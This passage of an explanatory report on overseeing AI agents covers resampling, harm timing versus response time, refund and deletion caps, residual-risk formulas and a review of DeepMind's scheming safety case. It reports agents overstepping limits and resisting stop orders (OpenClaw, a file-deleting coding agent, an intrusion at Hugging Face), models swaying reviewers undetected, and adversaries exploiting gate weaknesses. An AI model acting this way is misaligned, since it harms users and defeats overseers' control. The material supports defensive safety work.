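Under these conditions, the agent can mostly follow what it has learned, ask the mentor occasionally at random to keep learning, and always ask when the situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. With this strategy, both the total regret and the share of situations in which the agent asks go to zero as *T* grows.

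Regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question may fall very slowly. If describing a situation takes *n* numbers, the bound on regret shrinks roughly as *T*<sup>−1/(2*n*+1)</sup> and the bound on the number of questions grows as *T*<sup>(4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)</sup>, leaving out constants and logarithms. Over a million steps with *n* = 1, these formulas give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With *n* = 10, they give 0.52 and about 720,000. These are worst-case upper limits, so a real agent could do much better, but describing a customer's email takes far more than ten numbers, which makes the bounds weaker still.

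The first assumption is also doubtful for the shop. An email that leaks information can differ from a harmless one by a single character in the recipient's address, so a distance measure based on wording would treat the two as similar. Earlier tests found that people often approve harmful requests, but those tests asked people to accept or reject an agent's proposal, whereas the mentor here shows what they would do themselves. That may produce better decisions, but it takes more of the mentor's time.

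*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do their job well where some actions have permanent effects. The agent's average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking for help both go to zero. The extension still relies on advice carrying over between similar situations.

### Asking the agent again

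Resampling uses fewer resources than interrupting a person. In one example from *Soteria* (2026), a system that enforces rules on agents, the agent tries to skip a required check. Soteria blocks the call and returns an error that lists the permitted actions, and the agent then corrects itself. The list is important because an agent that receives only a refusal may keep proposing blocked calls and never finish, as Anand and colleagues found.

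Asking the agent for a new proposal helps only before any action has run. If the agent has already emailed the spreadsheet, a better proposal won't remove it from the stranger's inbox. Soteria also lets the agent try again after an error during execution. A payment may have gone through despite the error, so the shop should check with the payment provider before the agent retries, as it would after restoring the agent's memory.

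Suppose each proposal is harmful with probability 0.1 and the shop asks for three. If the proposals are independent, the chance that all three are harmful is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If the proposals share a single cause, such as a false instruction in a file the agent has read, they are all harmful or all harmless, and the chance that all are harmful stays at 0.1. Most real cases probably lie between this and full independence. Let *p* be the chance of a harmful proposal on a particular task. The chance that *k* proposals are all harmful is the average of *p*<sup>*k*</sup> over the tasks. When some tasks are riskier than others, this is larger than the *k*th power of the average *p*. If *p* is 0.91 on a tenth of the tasks and 0.01 on the rest, the average is still 0.1, but all three proposals are harmful about 7.5% of the time, which is 75 times the figure for independent proposals.

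According to *GURU* (2026), which applies the Simplex pattern to a hierarchy of AI agents, the main common-cause concern with digital controls in nuclear plants is also a software fault shared by every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs.

Even different designs can fail on the same cases. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 programs that people at two universities had written independently from the same specification. Each program was very reliable on its own, but across a million test cases, several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A likely reason is that some cases are hard for everyone. Three proposals from one model have much more in common than those programs did, including the training, the prompt and everything the agent has read. Using a different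 model for the second proposal should help, but both models may make the same mistake if they read the same misleading file.

The shop can measure the overlap by giving the agent each test task several times, with its tools disconnected, and counting how many tasks get only harmful proposals.

The shop also needs a check that can tell harmless proposals from harmful ones, and each retry gives a harmful proposal another chance to get through. Suppose a tenth of proposals are harmful, and the check misses 20% of those at random but never blocks a harmless one. If the shop refuses the task after one rejection, harmful actions run on 2% of tasks. If it allows up to three tries and the proposals are independent, that rises only to 2.2%. But if a tenth of the tasks produce only harmful proposals and the rest produce none, the chance that one gets through within three tries on such a task is 1 −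 0.8³, or about 49%, so harmful actions run on 4.9% of all tasks. With unlimited tries, one would eventually get through on every such task. The shop should therefore allow only one or two retries before it hands the task to the fallback.

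## How fast harm can happen

A fallback can save only what still exists when it takes over, so any claim that oversight will catch harm after an AI acts assumes that the damage takes longer than the response. Developers can easily leave this assumption unstated because it usually held when people, rather than AI systems, made the mistakes.

Much harm takes several steps. Let *P*, the path time, run from the agent's first harmful step to the step that does the lasting damage, and let *W* be the recovery window of that last step. If oversight can recognise the first step, the timing condition becomes

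*D* + *J* + *C* < *P* + *W*

Unlike *W*, *P* depends partly on the agent, so a developer who switches to a faster model may shorten it without noticing.

### Four ways to run out of time

A single destructive call makes *P* zero, so everything depends on *W*. The nine-second PocketOS deletion was survivable only because the hosting company had copies elsewhere. In September 2026 a developer alleged on Reddit that the coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The developer has since deleted the post, so the figure rests on one person's word. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* adds that the agent had been told to work on copies and leave the originals alone. While clearing out a test folder, it followed 614 links that led back to the live files. It also destroyed the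 stored history that the version-control program Git could have used to rebuild them, and the developer had no remote backup. A monitor that scans every five minutes would probably have detected the deletion only after the files and any means of restoring them were gone.

Rapid repetition mainly affects *C*, because each further action adds to what must be corrected. For example, the US markets regulator, the SEC (2013), found that on 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital's order router sent more than 4 million orders into the US stock market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. That is about 1,500 orders a second. When the orders stopped, Knight still held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. It eventually lost more than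 $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

Knight also had a warning before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, so a developer who counts them as detection would get *D* right and *J* badly wrong.

Correction can also fail because it depends on the agent's cooperation. In February 2026, an assistant called OpenClaw began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails in the inbox of Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, and continued despite her orders to stop, according to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*. OpenClaw had behaved properly on a test account. Revoking an agent's access from outside stops it more dependably than sending a message it has to obey.

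Running many agents in parallel can increase *J*. Suppose the online shop runs 20 copies of its support agent, and all of them read the same false instruction and start overwriting customer records. The person on call needs three minutes to judge each alert, and each agent loses its access while the person reads the next alert. The shop's worst-case response was 23 minutes without this reading time, so it is now 26 minutes for the first agent and 83 for the last. The database keeps old values for 40 minutes, which is long enough to restore the records damaged by the first five agents. A switch that suspends all 20 agents after the first bad alert would reduce the worst-case response to 26 minutes for every agent.

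Real attackers already work this way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and had the AI work on several at once. At the operation's peak, the AI made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. In one example, it worked for one to four hours, and a human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, it worked for two to six hours and the review took five to 20 minutes. At those ratios, one operator could supervise a couple of dozen AI runs. Anthropic took ten days after detection to map the operation, banning accounts as it found them. The AI also invented some results, so the attackers had to check its work, which slowed them down.

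Slow or delayed harm makes *D* longer than *W*. In 2005, Knight moved a piece of code, which broke a function that it no longer used but had left in the router. Nothing visible went wrong until new software triggered the function seven years later. An agent can also do unnoticed damage a little at a time. Suppose the shop's agent corrupts one customer record each day, the shop audits its records once a year, and its oldest backup is three months old. At the audit, the shop can restore the records damaged in the last three months, but no copy still has the correct values for the other 270 or so.

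If no single change looks wrong, the shop needs to compare its records with other evidence, such as customers' own emails, before the last clean backup expires. Scanning faster won't help. If the shop has 5,000 customers and checks 250 records at random after two months, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 60 bad records, with a month left to repair them.

An AI agent working at a moderate pace can still do harm if nobody is watching. *Agentic AI is increasing the pressure on organizations*, by Jones, who advises the security vendor Tanium, describes a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model under test broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The model took more than 17,000 actions in under five days with nobody directing it. That is roughly one action every 25 seconds, which is slow for an AI agent.

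### Response times set for human attackers

Security teams have long measured how soon an intruder gets from the first machine to another one, which they call breakout time. The security vendor CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018. Most of the newer speed figures also come from vendors, who profit when attacks look fast and who see only part of what happens. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*, collects several of them:

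| What the company timed | Time | Company |
|---|---|---|
| First machine to another, average, 2018 report | 1 hour 58 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| The same, 2025 report | 48 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| The same, 2026 report | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| The same, fastest case, 2026 report | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| First access to data theft, fastest cases, 2026 report | 72 minutes | Palo Alto Networks |
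| One group's handover of access to another, median, 2025 | 22 seconds | Mandiant (Google) |
| An AI agent's complete attack on a decoy system, July 2026 | 12 minutes 42 seconds | Amazon |

Expansión's *Los ciberdelincuentes ya usan IA* (2026) points out that the 29-minute average covers only criminal intrusions in which CrowdStrike saw the intruder reach a second machine. CrowdStrike did not attribute the 27-second case to AI, and its chief executive later called it "human speed with better tools". Palo Alto Networks puts its fastest thefts at 72 minutes after entry, but CrowdStrike saw one begin within four minutes, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026). In an August release, CrowdStrike (2026) describes another intruder who went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

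Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency with no product to sell, supports the direction of these figures but gives no times of its own. In November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said that AI made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were "new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). If the routes to harm are mostly old, developers can still use past incidents as a list of what to guard against, and mainly need to measure the times again.

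Those times are already too short for one well-known target. CrowdStrike's 1-10-60 rule told defenders to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and fix it in 60. That allows 60 minutes in total if all three limits are counted from the same start, or 71 if the stages run one after another. Either total fits within the 1 hour 58 minutes of 2018, but not within the later 48 or 29 minutes. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, told Columbus that the rule is "kind of dead". CrowdStrike's president went further and said that there was no gap left to measure, which is hard to reconcile with the company's own 29-minute average.

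The shop's 23 minutes is six minutes less than the average intruder takes to reach a second machine, but over 22 minutes more than the fastest takes. Reaching a second machine isn't permanent harm, so intruders usually need longer to do lasting damage. An agent inside the shop may need less time because it already has working access to customer records and refunds. It can also act much faster than a person. Meyers puts human attackers at dozens of commands an hour and AI agents at about 1,500, or one every 2.4 seconds. Modgil measured an interval of the same order of magnitude, 1.53 seconds between actions, in harmless debugging runs.

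Detection is often the quickest part of the response. In September 2026 attackers got into the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a nonprofit run by volunteers, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. By its own account, quoted by Columbus, the institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and nine more hours to contain it. Detection took about 1% of the total. The volunteers had to assemble in person, so a company with paid staff on call should respond faster. But Florian Roth, a researcher at the security company Nextron Systems, says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that deciding to take a live system offline can still take an hour, even when the alert arrived in seconds.

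The obvious remedy is to let software make that decision. According to Futurescot, the NCSC hopes that defensive agents will one day detect and contain breaches at machine speed. Its chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, has warned that such systems aren't yet mature enough to rely on. The shop's software could be simpler, because it would only have to suspend the support agent.

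Detection time, *D*, may also increase. The NCSC says that current AI attack tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but that future ones may not be. A developer whose estimate of *D* relies on an attack producing a burst of activity should record that as an assumption.

### Turning the assumption into a bound

The claim "we would notice in time" is too vague to test. A developer can instead state the shortest time in which the agent, with the permissions it has, could do a specified amount of permanent harm.

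The shop would first identify the fastest credible path to unacceptable harm. Suppose it can afford to lose £5,000 to wrong refunds, and the agent can issue refunds of £50. On the fastest path, the agent issues just over a hundred wrong refunds in a row, shortly before the payment provider sends its batch.

The shop would then measure that path with the model it currently uses. Waiting for the agent to misbehave would take too long, so the shop would connect the agent to a test payment account and tell it to issue the refunds as quickly as it can. Suppose the fastest of 30 runs takes 150 seconds. That time matters more than the average, but the next run could be faster still. If the runs are alike and independent, the chance of that is one in 31, or about 3%.

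A model might also hold back during the test or work inefficiently. The shop can check for this by timing an ordinary script that sends the same requests. If the script finishes in ten seconds, the payment service would let a quicker agent do the same. The script's time is the safer figure, provided the script sends requests in parallel where the service allows it.

Tests of deletion safeguards should run on copies that nobody needs. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a test that deleted the developer's actual files.

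Halving the measured time, as the half rule does, is a reasonable starting margin, but the margin also has to allow for agents getting faster. CrowdStrike's average fell by 40% in a year, and a path that shortened at that rate would take half the measured time after about 16 months, leaving no margin. But an average over thousands of intruders is a poor guide to one agent, whose speed can jump overnight when a new model replaces the old one.

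The bound therefore needs an expiry date and a list of changes that end it sooner. The shop might write: "With the model, tools and permissions in use on 1 December 2026, and one agent running, £5,000 of refunds takes at least 75 seconds. This lapses on 1 March 2027, or when any of these change." An assurance written for one model shouldn't carry over to a newer one without a new test. NCSC's December blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in frontier models changes "the risk calculus for all organisations".

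In this example, the shop needs 23 minutes but has only 75 seconds, or five seconds if it halves the script's time. No realistic improvement to its on-call rota would close that gap, so it has to make the path longer.

### Caps and enforced delays

Suppose the shop limits refunds to £500 in any 60 minutes, for all its agents together. The agent can refund £500 at once, but then has to wait an hour to refund more. Reaching £5,000 now takes at least nine hours, however fast the agent works. If the shop notices the first wrong refund and responds in 23 minutes, it loses at most £500.

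If the cap resets on the hour, the agent can issue £500 of refunds at 10:59 and another £500 at 11:00, which doubles the loss. If each of 20 agents has its own £500 cap, the shop could lose £10,000 in the first few minutes. The cap also has to cover anything else that works like money, such as gift vouchers.

An hourly cap does little to limit harm that nobody notices. At £500 an hour, the agent could give away £84,000 in a week. The shop could add a total budget of £3,000 that only a person can renew, after checking the refunds made since the last renewal. The undetected loss then stops at £3,000 unless that person approves bad refunds. If genuine refunds come to £1,500 a day, someone has to do this check every other day. When the budget runs out early, honest customers have to wait. The shop loses some goodwill, but the delay is usually easy to put right.

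Knight had set capital thresholds for the whole firm, but the SEC found that its controls could not block orders that exceeded them. It had also failed to connect the account that received the trades to its automated checks on total exposure, and it had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those coming in. Even a crude comparison, such as a limit of 100 outgoing orders for each of the 212 customer orders, would have stopped the router after about 14 seconds at its average pace. If the losses had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, Knight would have lost about $2.4 million by then, instead of the more than $460 million it did lose.

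The SEC also criticised Knight for reviewing its safeguards mostly by listing existing controls and checking that they worked as intended, instead of asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The shop can test its cap by having a script try to exceed it.

Rate limits also work for deletions if they apply to files rather than commands. At 100 files a minute, deleting 48,218 files would take about eight hours, and the shop would have lost 2,300 by the time it responded at 23 minutes. The limit would also slow legitimate work. About 7,300 of the files in the reported case were due for deletion anyway, and deleting those would have taken 73 minutes. A limit on commands would not have helped if the agent deleted everything with one command, as happened at PocketOS.

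Enforced delays lengthen *W*. If the shop holds every refund for an hour before sending it to the payment provider, the shortest window rises from almost nothing to 60 minutes, which is enough for the 23-minute response even under the half rule. Unlike a staged refund, which waits for approval, a delayed refund goes out automatically when the hour is up. This saves the reviewer's time, but a refund that the monitor misses still goes out. A delay also doesn't help if the response takes longer than the delay, so an hour would have made no difference to an organisation that needed 28 hours to contain an attack. The shop should therefore use both the delay and the cap, which limits the loss from refunds that the monitor misses.

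### When nobody knows the fastest path

A serious objection to any measured bound is that it covers only the paths someone thought of. Crane didn't know that his token could delete a database, and the developer who lost 48,218 files presumably didn't expect the agent to reach them through a test folder. AI may also be better than people at finding such paths. The NCSC warns that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. If the shop tests refunds but the main danger lies elsewhere, its 75-second figure doesn't measure how fast that harm could happen.

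Hard limits are a good answer to this where they apply, because they don't depend on finding the path. If the agent's refunds come from a separate account that holds £3,000, no sequence of refunds can cost more than £3,000, including sequences nobody has imagined. The shop then has to show that the agent has no other way to reach its money and can't top up the account or raise the limit itself, instead of having to predict what the agent will do. This is still a claim about unknown paths, but it is smaller, and people can check it by examining permissions. Roth similarly advises defenders to practise "defensive minimalism", which means removing every connection, feature and long-lived credential that nobody can justify keeping.

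Limits on money and deletions don't protect private data. A list of 20,000 customers at 50 bytes each is about one megabyte, the size of a photograph, so a cap on the size of outgoing messages is unlikely to stop it. A limit on reading works better. If the agent can open only 30 customer records an hour, collecting the whole list takes about four weeks, and a response within 23 minutes comes before the agent has opened more than 30 records. The shop would have to enforce the limit in the database itself, since an agent with direct access could fetch all the records with one query.

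Even then, the agent can disclose one customer's address in its first minute. If that customer is hiding from a violent former partner, the address may be the worst thing the shop could leak. A rate limit won't delay the first disclosure long enough for anyone to catch it, so the shop still has to check the email before it goes out.

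## Assembling the safety case and estimating the remaining risk

The online shop now has labels for its agent's actions, a gate, backups, an on-call rota, and limits on what the agent can spend and read. Each safeguard stops only some harms. Before the shop lets the agent run, someone has to argue that together the safeguards keep permanent harm rare enough, and estimate how much will still occur.

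### The argument tree

A safety case is usually a tree in which large claims can rest on smaller ones. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its parts as claims, which are either true or false; evidence, such as test results; and arguments, which explain why the evidence supports the claim.

The shop's top claim might read: "From 1 December 2026 to 1 March 2027, with the present model, tools, permissions and staffing, the support agent will cause permanent harm at an expected rate of less than one case a year." Four claims support it:

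| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop sorts actions correctly | A person checks every label, and testers try to undo each kind of action labelled reversible | Tools still do what they did when the shop labelled them | A tool or token can do more than its label suggests |
| The gate stops harmful irreversible actions | The catch rate on harmful requests planted in the shop's own queue | Real harmful requests resemble the planted ones | The harm depends on earlier steps that the reviewer can't see |
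| The shop undoes harmful reversible actions in time | Timed drills, from the action to a checked restoration | Somebody or something notices the harm | The harm looks like normal work until the backups expire |
| No effect bypasses the checks | Attempts to get out of the sandbox, a search for stray credentials, and a comparison of the gate's log with the payment and email services' records | The shop knows every route out | A forgotten credential or connection |

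These four claims cover every way a permanent harm can happen: the action bypassed the checks, the shop put it in the wrong class, the gate let it through, or the undo failed or came too late. The shop classes an action with several effects by its worst effect, so it counts the action only once.

A working case would have many more branches. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker describes ending up with a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones. The shop's claim about undoing actions would also break into smaller ones, such as the claim that the night shift has permission to restore the database.

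One mistake can also make all four claims fail. Someone who thinks, as Crane did, that a token can only manage web domains will label its calls harmless, put no gate in front of them, plan no recovery from them, and ignore the token when searching for dangerous credentials. The shop should therefore have a second person check the labels without seeing the first person's reasons.

### Expected permanent harms

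Let *N* be the number of actions the agent takes in a day and *h* the share that are harmful, so the agent takes *N* · *h* harmful actions a day. Suppose that harm falls evenly across all kinds of action. The harmful actions then divide into the same groups as the rest:

- A share *a* are irreversible, and the shop recognises them as such. The gate catches a share *g* of these, so *a*(1 − *g*) get through.
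- A share *b* are irreversible, but the shop has sorted them as reversible. They run without a check and nobody can undo them, so all of them do permanent harm.
- A share *c* are reversible. The undo fails or comes too late for a share *l* of these, which leaves *c* · *l*.

Adding the three gives the expected number of permanent harms a day:

*R* = *N* · *h* · [*a*(1 − *g*) + *b* + *c* · *l*]

(*R* is a rate of harm here, not a response time.) Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and one in 100,000 is harmful. That makes one harmful action every ten days, or 36.5 a year. With *a* = 0.006, *b* = 0.002, *c* = 0.992, *g* = 0.89 and *l* = 0.01, the yearly figures are:

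| Route to permanent harm | Share of harmful actions | Expected harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| The gate misses an irreversible action | 0.00066 | 0.024 |
| The shop has sorted an irreversible action as reversible | 0.00200 | 0.073 |
| The undo of a reversible action fails or comes late | 0.00992 | 0.362 |
| Total | 0.01258 | 0.459 |

So about 0.46 of the 36.5 harmful actions do permanent harm in an average year. If the harms are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 37%. The shares *a* and *b* add up to 0.8%, the proportion of irreversible calls in Anthropic's sample, and *g* is the catch rate of Anthropic's classifier on planted commands. The other values are assumptions.

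Failed and late undos make up 79% of the total, although the shop could in principle have repaired all of those harms. Reversible actions are so much more common than irreversible ones that a 1% failure rate causes more harm than everything the gate misses. A perfect gate would prevent only 0.024 harms a year, while halving *l* would prevent 0.18.

An *l* of 1% is also optimistic. If the monitor misses 10% of harmful reversible actions and nobody notices them before the recovery window closes, *l* is at least 10% and *R* is at least 3.7 a year, so the top claim fails no matter how good the gate is.

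The share *b* is hard to estimate because people disagree about labels. Waghmare and Sufi compared their labels with hints from the tools' developers, and the two differed on whether approval was needed for 61 of 481 tools. For 20 of those, following the hints would have skipped an approval that the labels required. The formula also has no term for effects that bypass the checks. If one harmful action in 80 had such an effect, *R* would roughly double.

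The shop can't settle these doubts by waiting, because it would need three years without a permanent harm to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below one a year, and it will have replaced the model long before then. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) handles uncertain inputs by running a simulation 5,000 times with different values, and warns that its scores are for comparing designs, not for predicting losses. The same caution applies to the estimate of 0.46, since varying *l* alone from 0.1% to 5% moves the result from 0.13 to 1.9 harms a year.

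### The size of the harm and who accepts it

*R* counts an email that reveals one address and an email with the full customer list as one harm each. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) includes the difference by adding up the risk from each kind of threat *z*:

Risk = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *q*<sub>*z*</sub> × (ω · *I*<sub>*z*</sub>) × ψ<sub>*z*</sub>

Here *q*<sub>*z*</sub> is how likely the threat is, *I*<sub>*z*</sub> lists its impacts, such as money lost or people affected, and ω gives the weight of each impact. The last factor, ψ<sub>*z*</sub>, is the exposure that remains once the controls are working, on a scale from 0 to 1. The square bracket in the shop's formula is the average of ψ<sub>*z*</sub> over all its harmful actions.

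Suppose that 999 in 1,000 of the shop's permanent harms cost £50 each and the other one sends out the customer list, at a cost of £2 million. The expected loss is then about £940 a year, including about £920 from the customer list. But in nearly every year the shop loses £50 or nothing, and about once in 2,200 years it loses £2 million.

In safety-critical industries, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), developers document what they have done to reduce a remaining risk, and a "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. The shop's owner might reasonably accept an occasional £50 loss. But the low average loss is a poor reason to lift the ban on emailing the customer list, since that average rests on guesses and the ban costs the shop almost nothing. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* keeps such hard rules outside the risk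 calculation, so that an imprecise estimate can't authorise an action the rules forbid.

### Accidents and adversaries

Mistakes that can spoil any action, such as a mistyped customer number, spread harm evenly across actions. Many real failures are probably accidents. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*, Google DeepMind analysed one million coding tasks and found that most of the problems it flagged came from overeager agents, not malicious ones.

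But overeager agents don't spread their mistakes evenly either. When something blocks their usual route, they look for another, and the routes still open tend to be ones nobody thought to guard. The PocketOS agent found its token this way. If a wrongly sorted action is ten times as likely to be harmful as any other, and the agent still takes 36.5 harmful actions a year, the expected number of permanent harms rises from 0.46 to about 1.1, which is above the shop's limit.

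An adversary chooses the weakest point. The adversary could be an outsider who hides instructions in a customer's email, or the agent itself if it has a hidden goal. Suppose the shop has labelled "export order history" as reversible, but the tool also sends a copy to an outside address. An adversary who knows this would use only this tool. The term in square brackets then becomes 1, and all 36.5 harmful actions do permanent harm, about 80 times as many as before. Neither *g* nor *l* affects this figure, so a better gate or a faster on-call rota wouldn't reduce it.

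If the shop fixes every label, the adversary can target the gate instead. At a miss rate of 11%, about four of the 36.5 would get through. That estimate is still too low if the adversary can work out which requests the gate misses, or can wait until nobody is on call before corrupting records that have a short recovery window. The 36.5 isn't fixed either, because the adversary decides how often to try.

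The shop therefore needs two separate claims. It can state an expected rate of accidents, but for adversaries it should state the most damage anyone could do through the agent. It should base that maximum on limits that hold whatever the agent attempts, such as a refund account that contains only £3,000.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about *scheming*, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It is an *inability* case, whose top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. It argues that companies already oversee their employees well enough to stop all but the most skilled from doing severe harm. To do such harm under similar oversight, a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. Gemini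 2.5 Pro did not show this combination in DeepMind's tests.

Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on this argument and published the result in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They judged that the tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities in real deployment. They also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that a safety case hasn't justified its conclusion. One of them challenges the reliance on human oversight.

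The reviewers object that DeepMind never specified who oversees the model's work, who may approve it, how long an intervention takes, or how anyone would shut the model down. They also doubt that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm by people. Besides Knight Capital, they cite the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a single change that no one was trying to hide.

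Even if oversight works for employees, it may not work for AI. A model can act faster than a person and produce more than anyone can read, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. Companies also have an economic reason to check less as they come to trust the model. Reviewers get tired, and a model can mislead them. In DeepMind's tests, models could sway people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. And if the model helps to write the monitoring software, the oversight is no longer independent of the model.

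DeepMind had raised many of these points itself. Its paper listed these defeaters: people might trust AI more than they trust colleagues, companies might oversee it less to save money, and it could act faster and on a larger scale. The paper also limited the case to the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers praise the paper for its clear structure and published tests, and say its gaps reflect the state of the whole field. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a deployment or meant it as research. They applied the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if the case was research, because a research paper may leave its defeaters open. They contacted DeepMind only to clarify the top claim before they started and to invite comments on a draft.

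DeepMind has since put more weight on controls. Its AI Control Roadmap of June 2026 treats the company's own agents as possible insider threats. According to The Decoder, people may review low-risk, reversible actions afterwards, but high-risk ones must be blocked before they run. DeepMind also measures how much of its agents' activity it monitors, how much misconduct it catches and how fast it responds, which the reviewers had found missing from the safety case.

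In October 2026, Google reported that it could not rule out that its newer model, without mitigations, was approaching the company's threshold for stealth and situational awareness (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*). An inability argument would be hard to sustain for such a model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a broader assessment of loss-of-control risks, with a section on its key assumptions. The company has also built a platform for monitoring its agents and responding to them.

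The objection about intervention time is the most useful one for claims about timing. "People oversee the model" gives no times for detection, decision or correction, so nobody can compare their total with a recovery window. Comparing the agent with human employees doesn't provide those times either. At 10,000 actions a day, the shop's agent takes about 160 actions during a 23-minute response, while an employee who takes 100 actions in an eight-hour day takes about five. The same oversight at the same speed therefore leaves about 30 times as many agent actions to check and perhaps undo. A timing claim should specify how long the response takes, when that time starts, who has the authority to intervene, and how many actions the agent can take during the response.

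### A claim of less than 1 in 40,000

In August 2026, two of the reviewers and four new colleagues tried to build a better case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional case in which a company called RobotCorp wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The case started from DeepMind's argument but isn't DeepMind's. Its top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

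Barrett and colleagues then assign half of this allowance, 1 in 20,000, to harm that involves human malice. They split the other half equally between mistakes and scheming, so scheming gets 1 in 40,000. Adding the parts back together works only if each possible harm belongs to exactly one branch. They assign mixed cases to their main cause, but they haven't yet tested this rule on such cases.

No company could demonstrate a risk of 1 in 40,000 by observation, because that would take about 120,000 three-month periods (30,000 years) without harm. The figure has to come from several layers of protection. Two layers that each miss one attempt in 200 would together miss one in 40,000, but only if they fail independently. The RobotCorp case relies on physical limits built into the robots and on checks of the code. Barrett and colleagues record that they have not derived the target, and nearly all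 the evidence for the checks is marked as still to be gathered. They therefore changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more safety work. The case is a good model for setting out a claim, but it gives no reason to think that a real agent meets this target.

Its treatment of oversight is a clear improvement on DeepMind's. Barrett and colleagues dropped the assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people, because no measurement could prove it wrong. They instead require the checks to catch a share *E* of planted harmful code changes before anyone adds them to the product. They also describe the opponent, which makes the claim specific enough for a tester to try to refute. The opponent writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, knows the whole review process, and can spread an attack over many small changes, but it can't alter the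 checking tools.

They also raise three defeaters about timing. First, harmful code may reach a product before anyone responds. They propose checking code before it joins the product, so that a slow reviewer delays the code instead of missing the deadline. If a later check finds a problem, the company suspends the agent and withdraws everything it has contributed since the last clean version. Second, a model may become more capable during the three months, so any update has to pass the tests again. Third, suspending the agent does not remove code from robots that customers already have. Barrett and colleagues rely on the physical limits and product recalls for that code, and count what remains as residual risk.

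### When to reopen the case

A safety case describes the system as it was when tested, but agents change often. Lee and colleagues point out that a company using another developer's model may not control when the model changes, or even know that it has. DeepMind's reviewers add that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities, such as planning, that an inability case depends on the system lacking.

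RobotCorp reopens its safety case whenever the model version, the software around the model or the model's permissions change. Until the new version passes, the agent may propose code but can't add it to the product. That is a sensible default for the shop too, since an agent that only drafts refunds and emails is still useful. But RobotCorp's list leaves out changes to the people who oversee the agent. If the shop cuts its night shift, a response that took 15 minutes may take until morning, even though the agent hasn't changed.

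| Change | What it can affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The harmful share *h*, the gate's catch rate *g*, and the agent's speed | Planted requests and speed tests |
| Tools | The shares *a*, *b* and *c* | Labels and trial undos |
| Permissions | The share *b*, and routes around the checks | Credential searches and attempts to leave the sandbox |
| Staffing | The catch rate *g* and the share of failed or late undos *l* | Timed drills, including at night |

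A rise in the number of actions should also be grounds for reopening the safety case. Doubling the number of actions doubles the number of harms even if nothing else changes, and the extra alerts may slow the on-call person's response.

Some of these checks can be quick. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use a new model more widely as an agent. A day is long enough to rerun automated tests, but not to find out how well weekend staff cope.

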